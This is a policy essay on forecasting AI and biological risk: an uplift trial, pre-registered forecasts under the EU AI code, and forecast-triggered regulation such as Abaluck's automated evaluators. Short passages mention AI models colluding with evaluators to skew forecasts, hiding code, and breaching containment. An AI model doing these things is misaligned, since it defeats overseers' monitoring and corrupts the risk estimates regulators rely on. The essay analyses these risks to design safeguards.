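The first forecast already applies, since the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could match the top virologists as early as April 2025. But a single year will provide very little evidence, because the chance of 2028 passing without an epidemic is 98.5 per cent under this forecast and 99.7 per cent under the original one.

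Forecasts of causal effects can be scored when somebody runs an experiment. Parry, Williams and colleagues report an example in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

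| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. About five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. But if the forecast of 27 per cent had been right, about 20 novices with AI would have succeeded. Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least accurate, although the groups of forecasters were too small for much confidence in that ranking.

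After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The earlier panel had said the risk would be 1.5 per cent once AI passed the virology test, which it had done by the time of the later survey. The two surveys had different participants and defined the outbreak slightly differently, but officials should still be wary of assuming that experts will revise their forecasts as much as they say they will.

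Regulators could create more of these opportunities. For example, a government planning compulsory DNA screening could first require it of a randomly chosen half of suppliers and ask forecasters how many fake orders for dangerous sequences each half would fill. It would be able to score the forecasts within months. The link between such orders and an epidemic would remain a matter of judgement, as it was for Active Site's trial. When Parry and colleagues asked what would follow if a repeat of that trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the median forecaster put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7 per cent, an estimate no laboratory can test.

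## Requiring pre-registered forecasts from agencies and companies

Parry and colleagues could score predictions about the laboratory trial because the forecasters had made them before anyone knew the results. Reformers want governments to require such advance forecasts from agencies and AI companies. An agency would predict the effects of a new rule before adopting it. For example, it might predict what share of fake orders for dangerous DNA sequences suppliers will still fill in two years. An AI company would predict what its next models will be able to do, and when. Somebody outside the organisation would keep a dated copy of each forecast.

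The argument for pre-registration has four premises. Dated forecasts stop people from misremembering what they expected, show where they disagree, build a track record, and give officials advance notice of what is coming. The strength of these premises differs between agencies and companies, because an agency has to guess how other people will respond to its rule, while a company partly controls the event it is predicting.

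### Why memory is not enough

Good evidence shows that people misremember their forecasts. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later asked the students to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the outcomes they believed had happened.

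People can also change what they count as success. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease from before and after 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome in advance. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary care. If an agency's screening rule fails to stop dangerous orders, the agency could easily call the rule a success for raising awareness among suppliers, but a registered forecast would make that harder.

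### How accurate agencies have been

American agencies already publish predictions about their rules. Executive Order 12866, signed in 1993, requires them to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before adopting them, and a 2003 White House guideline directed them to give probability distributions for the most expensive ones. This leaves a dated record of predictions, but usually nobody goes back to check it.

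The best-known check of regulators' cost estimates, by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson in 2000, covered 28 rules. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 25 per cent of what later studies found. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3, which seems to support the common view that regulation costs less than agencies expect.

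But for rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Estimates of total cost were too high mainly because the rules had done less than the agencies expected. Suppose an agency expects 200 DNA suppliers to spend $50,000 each on screening, but only 120 comply. The rule costs $6 million instead of $10 million, but only because 80 suppliers are not screening anyone. If the agency had registered only the total cost, it would seem to have been too pessimistic.

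Harrington and his co-authors found real savings in rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Companies found cheaper ways to comply than regulators had foreseen.

In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed agencies' estimates of the ratio of benefits to costs for 47 rules. The estimates were accurate for 11 rules, too optimistic for 22 and too pessimistic for 14. Harrington examined a larger set the next year and found that agencies tended to overestimate both benefits and costs, which left no clear bias in the ratio. That gives little reason to trust the agencies' methods, because the two errors may not cancel out for the next rule.

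These reviews cover a tiny part of American regulation, since federal agencies issue thousands of rules a year and researchers could include only those that somebody had studied afterwards, which may be unusual. Pre-registration would therefore add little unless the agency also registers how it will measure the result and sets aside money to do so. It should register each part of the forecast separately. For DNA screening, these would be the number of suppliers that comply, the cost to each and the share of fake orders that still get through. Budget offices such as the OBR already have to audit their own forecasts, but most regulators do not.

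An agency's lawyers might object to publishing forecasts, because companies often sue to overturn American rules and could use an agency's statement that its rule has a 30 per cent chance of failing. Judges generally review a rule on the evidence the agency had when it adopted it, so a forecast that later proves wrong should do less damage in court than an admission of doubt at the start. Agencies therefore have a reason to exaggerate their confidence, and scoring would expose this only years later.

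### The Social Science Prediction Platform

Academic researchers already collect forecasts of experimental results through the Social Science Prediction Platform, which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt launched in 2020. A research team describes its experiment on the site, other people predict the result, and the team compares the predictions with what it finds.

DellaVigna, Vivalt and Devin Pope had argued for such a platform in the journal *Science* the year before. One reason they gave was that readers often dismiss a result as obvious once they see it. Another was that a finding of no effect is more interesting, and easier to publish, if experts had expected a large one. Forecasts can also help researchers choose which of several treatments to test.

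Related research suggests that people predict better in fields where they see results. DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos studied 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to things like government letters. The changes they tested raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in nudge trials from academic journals. Most forecasters overestimated the effects in the units' trials, but those who worked in nudge units were about right on average. This gives some support to the premise about track records, though people who take such jobs may differ in other ways.

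A regulator could use the platform's method whenever it tests a rule on a random half of companies, but the method would be much less useful for a rule that applies to every company from the first day.

### The European forecasting measure

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make forecasts. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code describes one way to do that. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show that they comply with the law by following the code. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the obligations in that chapter. A signatory can therefore leave the code, but it can't ignore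 the forecasting measure and still claim to follow the code.

Measure 1.1(2)(c), which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to each systemic risk for which a company has defined tiers of dangerous capability. The company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. For instance, Anthropic puts its Mythos 5.1 model at CB-1 in biology. If Anthropic used the CB levels as its tiers, it would have to estimate when it will have a model that reaches CB-2.

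Companies may answer with "time ranges or probability distributions". They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on forecasts or surveys produced jointly with other companies. The estimate goes into the company's safety framework, which it must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Each update to the framework needs a version number, a date and a list of what has changed and why. The framework is therefore a reasonable dated record, which the AI Office could use to see whether a company keeps pushing back its estimated date.

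The code doesn't require anyone to score the estimates, and it lets companies give time ranges, which makes scoring difficult. A company that answers "between 2027 and 2035" will probably be right but will have told the regulator almost nothing. If it doesn't say how confident it is in the range, nobody can tell whether a miss is due to bad luck or poor forecasting.

A range becomes scoreable once it has a probability. Gneiting and Raftery describe a rule that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a range that should contain the true date 80 per cent of the time, the penalty is ten times the size of the miss. Suppose two companies use the same tier and both reach it in the same month:

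| Forecast, with 80% confidence | Width | Miss | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range, which the event misses by 2 months | 12 months | 2 months | 12 + 20 = 32 |
| Narrow range, which the event misses by 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 12 + 60 = 72 |
| Wide range, which contains the event | 48 months | None | 48 |

A company can't score well just by being vague, and it is penalised less for a small miss than for four years of vagueness. The AI Office could get most of this benefit by asking every signatory for an 80 per cent range.

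### Pooled forecasts

A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the code. In March 2026 it discussed pooling the companies' forecasts once or twice a year, with the names removed. This would give officials and the public some idea of when the industry expects dangerous capabilities, without revealing any one company's plans.

The Commission appears not to have published a decision on the idea. The taskforce next took up the safety chapter in July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that it discussed how to monitor models after release and what a company may do if a rival releases something unsafe, and the summary does not mention forecasts. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a detailed legal interpretation of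 a different part of the code, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. A similar report on the forecasting measure could settle what counts as an acceptable range.

A pooled forecast also needs everyone to predict the same thing, but at present companies define their own tiers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that the AI Office has to enforce the law against definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' evaluations of biological risk also differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company's next tier means helping a student copy a known pathogen and another's means replacing a team of virologists, the average of their forecast dates doesn't predict when either will happen.

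The same difficulty means that registered forecasts may not reveal real disagreement. One company might say 2027 and another 2030 because they are answering different questions, even if they agree completely about the technology. The AI Office could avoid this by writing a few common questions, such as when any company will have a model that reaches a stated score on a named virology test.

Pooling would also hide most of each company's track record. If the group's median date is two years late, no company is accountable for the error, and the public can't learn whose forecasts to trust next time. The pool would also leave out some important developers. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, but Meta and the leading Chinese developers aren't on the list.

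### Later changes to the rules

The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that simplifies parts of the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It does not suspend or delay the obligations on general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, 2026), so the forecasting measure still has its legal basis. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the Commission assesses whether codes of practice are adequate and publishes its conclusions. The text also sets fines for misleading answers to the AI Office, but the article that contains them is about AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and not the underlying models.

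The amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says the AI Office should aim to have companies report their results under a code, measured against performance indicators where appropriate. The accuracy of past forecasts could be one of those indicators, so the Office might be able to start scoring forecasts without a new law.

Enforcement began on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Since October, an independent scientific panel has helped the Office write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office asked about every case of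 a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. These questions are sensible, but they all concern past events. The Office could also have asked the companies for the probability of another breach in the next six months, which it could later have compared with what happened.

### What companies have said in public

Companies' published frameworks have mostly described dangerous capabilities without estimating when they will arrive. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025 both defined capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards, but neither gave a probability of reaching one by a stated year. The companies may have given the AI Office estimated dates in private. The code requires them to publish at most a summary of their frameworks, and only where that helps to manage the risks.

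They wouldn't need to invent a format. METR (2025) published a template for a framework based largely on the European code, with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

Some companies have given warnings in the safety documents for particular models. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross its "high" threshold for biological risk "in the near future". The same month Anthropic saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. That spring Google thought it "possible" that a model would reach the company's first critical level for hacking in the next few months.

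These statements are decent evidence for the premise about warning. Anthropic released its next model with the stronger safeguards in May, and by July OpenAI was treating a new product as "high" risk in biology. Outside forecasters could hardly have been so specific, because they don't know a company's training schedule or unpublished test results.

These cases also show the problem with forecasts made only in words. Google said "possible", which no outcome could have proved wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were acting as a precaution, without having established that the models were that dangerous, so even the two successful warnings have no agreed outcome. Each company could have added a percentage, a date and the name of a test in one more sentence.

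Public surveys have done this for less sensitive questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* repeats a 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse. It reports that the 2025 forecasters expected the public to pay more attention to AI than it did.

### Shading the numbers

A company has reasons to misstate its forecast in either direction, since an early date might impress investors and recruits and a late one might delay inspections. Outsiders cannot assume that these errors will cancel out.

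A fine based on the Brier score reduces this problem, but it can't remove it. Suppose the AI Office charged companies $10 million times their squared error, and a company honestly believed that its next model had a 30 per cent chance of reaching a new tier by June. Suppose also that every percentage point it took off its forecast saved it $20,000 in expected regulatory trouble. If it takes off d points, its expected gain in dollars is

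20,000d − 1,000d²

which is largest when d is 10. The company reports 20 per cent, saves $200,000 in trouble and pays an extra $100,000 in expected fines. Doubling the fine halves the lie to five points. The penalty for a very small lie is always close to zero, so any company that gains something from a lower number should shade it a little.

The company can also influence how its forecast is resolved, because it usually designs the tests, runs them and decides whether the model has reached the tier. A company that forecast 2028 could run an easier test, redraw the boundary of the tier or put off its conclusion until January. An outside judge with access to the models would make this much harder. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such a team would be well placed to settle forecasting questions.

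### Lawsuits

Companies could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to write forecasts down, because a written forecast can be used against them in court. If a company forecasts a 5 per cent chance that somebody will use its model in a serious attack, releases the model and is then sued by the victims, their lawyers will present the forecast as proof that the company knew the danger. The economist Kip Viscusi found in experiments around 2000 that mock jurors awarded more in punitive damages against car makers that had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement beforehand.

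The AI Act adds another risk, because it allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a model developer that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information on request. A forecast that turns out wrong is not necessarily incorrect information, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer a vague forecast. The code's introduction offers some reassurance by stating that information about future developments is "subject to change". It also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doesn't say the same about forecasting one.

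American securities law has a better model. A 1995 act protects listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings or the investor can't show that the company knew they were false. It doesn't cover initial public offerings or lawsuits by people who have been injured.

### Trade secrets and competition law

A company's rivals would benefit from knowing when it expects a more capable model. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but that doesn't seem to have reassured everybody. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that, in March 2026, an official said larger companies had been hesitant to share information with the AI Office. That information included a summary of training data that the law requires them to publish.

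Competition law creates a problem even if companies are willing to forecast jointly. Rivals who tell each other when they will launch products can use the information to avoid competing, and European guidelines treat exchanges about future plans as especially suspect. The code allows joint forecasts but can't exempt anyone from competition law.

Until the government withdrew it in 2023, American officials had a rule of thumb for surveys among competing hospitals, which lawyers also applied in other industries. A survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, at least five organisations contributed, none supplied more than a quarter of any figure, and the data were over three months old. A pooled AI forecast could meet most of these conditions if the AI Office ran it, but it could not meet the last because a forecast is about the future.

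The Office may also struggle to find five contributors. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, and fewer will be close to any particular tier. If the Office published the average date from five companies, each could subtract its own and learn the average of the other four. If only two contributed, each could work out the other's date exactly. The median of a larger group reveals less, and the Office could refuse to publish a figure when too few companies answer.

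### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can make it come true. If a company says it will reach a new tier by June, its rivals may hurry, and its own staff may treat June as a deadline.

Warnings have the opposite problem, because the point of a warning is to prevent the event. Suppose the chance that someone steals a dangerous model this year is 40 per cent if nobody says anything, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads to enough extra security to lower the chance by half a point. A company that publishes 40 per cent reduces the real chance to 20 per cent, and looks too pessimistic. If it wants a good score, it should publish the number f for which

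f = 0.40 − 0.5f

or about 27 per cent. This forecast is accurate once people have reacted to it. But it understates what would happen if they did nothing, which is what an official deciding on a security budget needs to know.

The company should therefore give the 40 per cent and state the assumption behind it, such as no new security spending. A judge would score the forecast only if the assumption held. The assumption has to be in the original record, because otherwise a company could always excuse a bad forecast by claiming afterwards that circumstances had changed.

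### How little a short record proves

Suppose a company registers ten possible incidents, gives each a 5 per cent chance, and two of them happen. A newspaper could fairly report that incidents were four times as common as the company had predicted. But if all ten forecasts were right and the events were independent, the chance of at least two would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.086

or about 9 per cent. If 12 companies each registered ten such forecasts, and all were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one of them looked this bad through luck alone.

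The events probably aren't independent either. One leap in a model's abilities could cause several incidents at once. If the ten events formed five pairs, and the two events in each pair always happened together, the chance of at least two events would rise to 23 per cent.

Two incidents are still some evidence that the company understated its risks. If each of the ten independent events really had a 20 per cent chance of happening, exactly two would happen about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent if the company's forecasts were right. An official who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the company was understating its risks this much should now raise that to about 50 per cent. That would justify asking the company for its reasoning, but not fining it.

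More forecasts would make it possible to tell poor forecasting from bad luck. If 10 of 50 independent events happened after a company had given each a 5 per cent chance, luck would be a very poor explanation. The European measure will produce far fewer than 50 forecasts. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider, so a company that updates its framework once a year gives about four estimates, and these are mostly revisions of the previous year's. A regulator that wants a track record within a few years has to add questions that resolve quickly, such as what a model will score on published tests or how many attacks on its filters will succeed.

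### Choosing a design

Most of these obstacles depend on who sees the forecast, and when.

| Design | Who gets a warning | Whose track record it builds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Everyone | Each company's | Reveals plans to rivals and encourages companies to shade their numbers |
| Pooled and anonymised | Everyone | Only the group's | No company answers for its forecast |
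| Sealed deposit, opened after two years | Nobody until then | Each company's | Too late to act on |
| Confidential filing, published after two years | The regulator | Each company's | Depends on the regulator to keep secrets and read the filings |

A company can make a sealed deposit without trusting anyone. It runs its forecast through a standard program that turns any document into a short code, called a hash, and publishes only the code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the document, but when the company releases the document, anyone can run it through the same program and check that the code matches. The document also needs some random text, because otherwise a rival could try all 101 whole percentages to see which one gives the published code.

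A company could easily cheat by depositing ten different forecasts and opening only the best one. A registry can prevent this by numbering the deposits and requiring companies to open all of them on a fixed date. A fixed date is better than waiting for the outcome, because a company could keep claiming that the outcome wasn't clear yet.

Confidential filing with later publication seems the best choice for companies. The regulator gets its warning at once, and after two years a forecast about the next model has lost most of its commercial value. The AI Office could publish a pooled median in the meantime. The Office would need staff to study the filings. In July 2025, the people who led the code's drafting warned that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit, which would be well suited to this work.

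An outside organisation should score the forecasts, because a company would grade itself too generously and the AI Office might be tempted to use a bad score against the company in another dispute. The scorers could also put the same questions to independent forecasters. That would show whether a company did badly because the questions were hard, and a large gap between its forecast and theirs would be a reason to query the company's forecast before the outcome was known.

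Companies need legal protection for honest mistakes, or their lawyers will make the forecasts too vague to be useful. American pilots already have such protection. Since the 1970s they have been able to report unintentional errors to a system run by NASA, which cannot punish them, and a pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar safe harbour for AI forecasts would bar regulators from fining a company because its forecast was wrong, and would keep the forecast out of lawsuits over injuries.

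The protection should end if the company lied. A regulator can't prove a lie from the outcome, as the ten incidents show, but it can compare the registered forecast with what the company told its board and investors. If the company told its board 40 per cent and the AI Office 10 per cent in the same week, the regulator doesn't need to wait for a track record.

Agencies need much less confidentiality than companies, because they have few trade secrets and no competitors. A regulator could add five dated predictions to the analysis it already publishes with each major rule, name the data that will be used to check them, and pay a university to report the results three years later.

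## Regulation triggered by forecasts

A regulator that receives a registered forecast can choose to do nothing about it. A forecast trigger removes that choice by requiring an authority or company to act once the forecast probability of a disaster passes a set level, for example by delaying an AI model or stopping a line of virus research. Supporters want governments to act before anyone has demonstrated a danger, because the demonstration may come too late. But a government that commits to following a forecast must follow it even when it is wrong.

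### Capability triggers

Leading AI companies already have rules about when to act, but these mostly depend on what tests show a model can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company names a dangerous capability and promises to delay any model that has it until certain protections are in place. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is advising an amateur well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

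People who disagree about AI can still accept the same promise to improve protections if a model reaches a given capability. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks companies will soon have to improve their protections, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects them to pay for little more than some tests. A regulator can also repeat the tests, because they are run on a model that exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes capability thresholds as easier to measure than risk thresholds but a less direct indicator of risk.

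Tests can miss a capability that would appear with a different prompt or further training. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, such as the assumption that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Tests also can't find a capability until some model has it, and by then someone could have stolen the model. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by having the company act when easier tests suggest the capability is close. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) develops a similar idea.

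A buffer is already a rough forecast. In its early safety framework, which Karnofsky quotes, OpenAI even promised stronger security if a model was "forecasted to reach" the company's high risk level.

### The case for using forecasts

The harm an AI model could cause depends not only on its dangerous capabilities but also on how many people try to misuse it, whether its filters stop them, and whether DNA suppliers refuse their orders. A forecast of the harm can take all of these factors into account.

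*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several arguments for limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A government can measure hacking and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid putting most of its effort into the smaller one. A company that has to accept a limit in advance can't decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It can still look for the cheapest way to get below the limit.

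Even so, they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. Companies would use the estimates to help set those thresholds. A high estimate could also require a company to notify the regulator or run more tests, without automatically stopping a release.

### When a probability is high enough

A simple rule shows how high a forecast has to be to justify acting. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that acting costs C and removes a share r of the risk. The action saves p × L × r on average, so it is worth taking if

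p × L × r > C

or, equivalently, if p > C / (L × r).

Suppose delaying an AI model would cost $2 billion, the disaster would cost $500 billion, and the delay would halve the probability of the disaster. The government should then impose the delay if the probability without it is above 2 / (500 × 0.5) = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

Suppose one credible forecaster says 0.1 per cent and another says 5 per cent. The delay costs $2 billion, and its expected saving is $0.25 billion if the first is right or $12.5 billion if the second is. The ordinary average of the two forecasts is 2.55 per cent, which would trigger the delay. But some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for small probabilities. Here that is the square root of the two forecasts' product, 0.7 per cent, which wouldn't trigger it. Legislators who write a forecast trigger into law therefore have to specify how to combine forecasts, and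 companies would have good reason to lobby over the formula.

The size of the loss matters as much. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the threshold falls to 0.004 per cent and both forecasters would recommend the delay. A forecast trigger adds little for disasters this large, because almost anyone who takes the risk seriously will give a probability above the threshold.

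### Abaluck's proposal

The economist Jason Abaluck published a detailed design for a forecast trigger in June 2026. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would have AI systems make the forecasts, using information from inside the companies:

1. A government agency or outside body builds several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on AI models of different origins.
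2. Every leading AI company gives the evaluators read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators run on secure computers with no outgoing connection, and they produce only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.
3. Each evaluator independently forecasts dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the company carries on with its current plans.
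4. The evaluators also forecast more frequent events, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. The regulator compares their accuracy with that of human forecasters before relying on them.
5. If the probability of a disaster passes the threshold, the company pauses frontier development and human auditors investigate.
6. The company resumes when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

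In the last step, Abaluck's evaluators forecast what would happen if the company started again. A pause lowers the immediate risk, so a regulator who looked only at the current risk might end the pause at once, see the risk jump and order another pause.

In June, Abaluck thought the best AI systems were still less accurate than proven superforecasters, and wanted to supplement the AI forecasts with human ones. AI systems have since nearly matched superforecasters on short-range questions. An evaluator would also have access to information that outsiders lack, and could update its forecasts far more often than a human panel could.

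Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a prediction-market contract, and lists five things that it has to fix:

| What the question fixes | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| The condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 for general use through its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards |
| The outcome and its severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
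| The deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| The place and population | People anywhere in the world |
| The model's causal role | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it |

The causal role would be the hardest part to judge, since an attacker might destroy his computer or die before anyone questioned him. The list should have a sixth item, the name of whoever decides.

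Because the forecasts are conditional on release, the record can't show false alarms. If the evaluators give a 3 per cent chance of disaster and the regulator blocks the release, nobody can score that forecast, whereas a forecast of 0.3 per cent would be scored because the release would go ahead. Over time, the record would include any disasters the evaluators missed but none of the unnecessary pauses they caused, so a system that was far too cautious could look excellent.

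The regulator also has to combine forecasts of different disasters. Abaluck suggests that it might use the highest one as the headline figure. Adding up the risks would be safer. If the threshold were 0.8 per cent, using only the highest forecast would let a company run five independent risks of 0.7 per cent each without triggering a pause, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3.5 per cent.

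Abaluck admits that such forecasts "do not reveal the right action", because they give the risk under current plans, not the effect of changing those plans. Suppose the evaluators put the chance of an attack using GPT-7 at 3 per cent. Blocking the release might remove most of the risk if no other model could help the attackers as much, but it would remove almost none if they could easily download an equally capable model. An attack could meet Abaluck's causal condition in either case, because GPT-7 might contribute substantially even if the attackers had an alternative. In the second case, r in the threshold rule is close to zero, so no probability would be high enough to justify the delay.

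### Speed limits on technology

Abaluck hopes that forecasts could help governments set speed limits on AI. Two MIT economists, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), propose such limits in *Technology Speed Limits*. They study a company scaling up a technology that may turn out to be good or dangerous. Everyone can learn which it is by using it more widely, which is risky if scaling up can't be undone, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

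The regulator caps how far the company may have scaled the technology by each date, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the right cap gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however much more risk it is willing to take. That cap is the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

A hypothetical example shows why a cap can be enough. Suppose wider release of a model would bring society $10 billion if the model is safe and cost it $100 billion if it is dangerous. Release is then worthwhile for society only if the chance of danger is below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. A company that would get the full gain but bear only $20 billion of the loss would go ahead at anything below 10/30, or about 33 per cent. So if the company holds back voluntarily, it must have seen evidence that the chance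 of danger is at least 33 per cent, and society would want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore only has to stop the company from widening release too fast.

Their second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. This is useful in AI policy, where companies might otherwise gamble that an inconvenient rule won't last.

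The guarantee holds when the regulator is ignorant about the company, but not when it misreads its own evidence, so a badly calibrated forecast would produce a bad cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them. They also think that, in hindsight, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because later models did no significant harm and people learned a lot from them.

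### From frequent events to disasters

Abaluck's validation step assumes that an evaluator that forecasts release dates and test scores well will also forecast catastrophes well. Good results would show that inside information helps, but they would be very weak evidence of whether the evaluator can tell a 0.5 per cent risk from a 2 per cent one. An evaluator that never gives any event less than 1 per cent, like the forecaster G in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, could have an excellent score on release dates. With a threshold of 0.8 per cent, it would stop every company from releasing anything.

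The evidence from human forecasters is also discouraging, since their accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had no meaningful correlation with their views about long-run risk. A regulator could make the test more relevant by including questions about many unlikely events, such as serious failures of a particular filter or thefts of confidential files.

Evaluators may also lack evidence that isn't in a company's code. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. An evaluator would need both kinds of secret to forecast a biological attack, which makes the secure computers in Abaluck's plan even more important.

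### Hiding evidence and steering the number

Once a risk forecast can stop a product launch, companies have a strong incentive to keep it low. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and splitting a risk into steps that different people estimate. For a biological attack, separate assessors might consider the idea, the acquisition of a pathogen, its production, its preparation as a weapon and its release. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but small errors compound. If all five estimates are 20 per cent too low, the final probability is 67 per cent too low.

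Under Abaluck's proposal, evaluators would make the forecasts instead of the company, but they would still depend on what its staff write down. An engineer who writes in a shared document that a new model frightens her could trigger a six-month pause for her employer, so managers would soon learn to have such conversations in person. Abaluck proposes audits to check that evaluators receive complete information, and penalties for wilful concealment, including criminal charges and loss of permission to train frontier models. These might deter a company from deleting files, but it is hard to prosecute anyone for concerns that were never written down. The company might also become less safe, because its own safety staff rely on written warnings.

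The AI models could hide evidence too. Abaluck worries that a company's model might collude with an evaluator, for example by offering it something in return for a misleading forecast. The proposed defences are to use evaluators of different origins, keep companies from learning which ones the regulator uses, and send an alert whenever a model tries to communicate with an evaluator. Abaluck doubts that anyone can completely prevent models from hiding code, and wants the evaluators to account for this risk in their forecasts.

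The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes using human-led organisations instead. Several independent assessors would get the same access as company employees, and the government would take a weighted average of their risk estimates. The group expects companies to press the assessors for low risk estimates. It also warns that a government could punish a company it disliked more easily through subjective risk estimates than through a rule on how companies divide their computing power, which would apply to all companies equally.

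### Choosing the threshold

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly set acceptable levels of risk for nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

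These limits vary so widely that an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few worked them out from costs and benefits.

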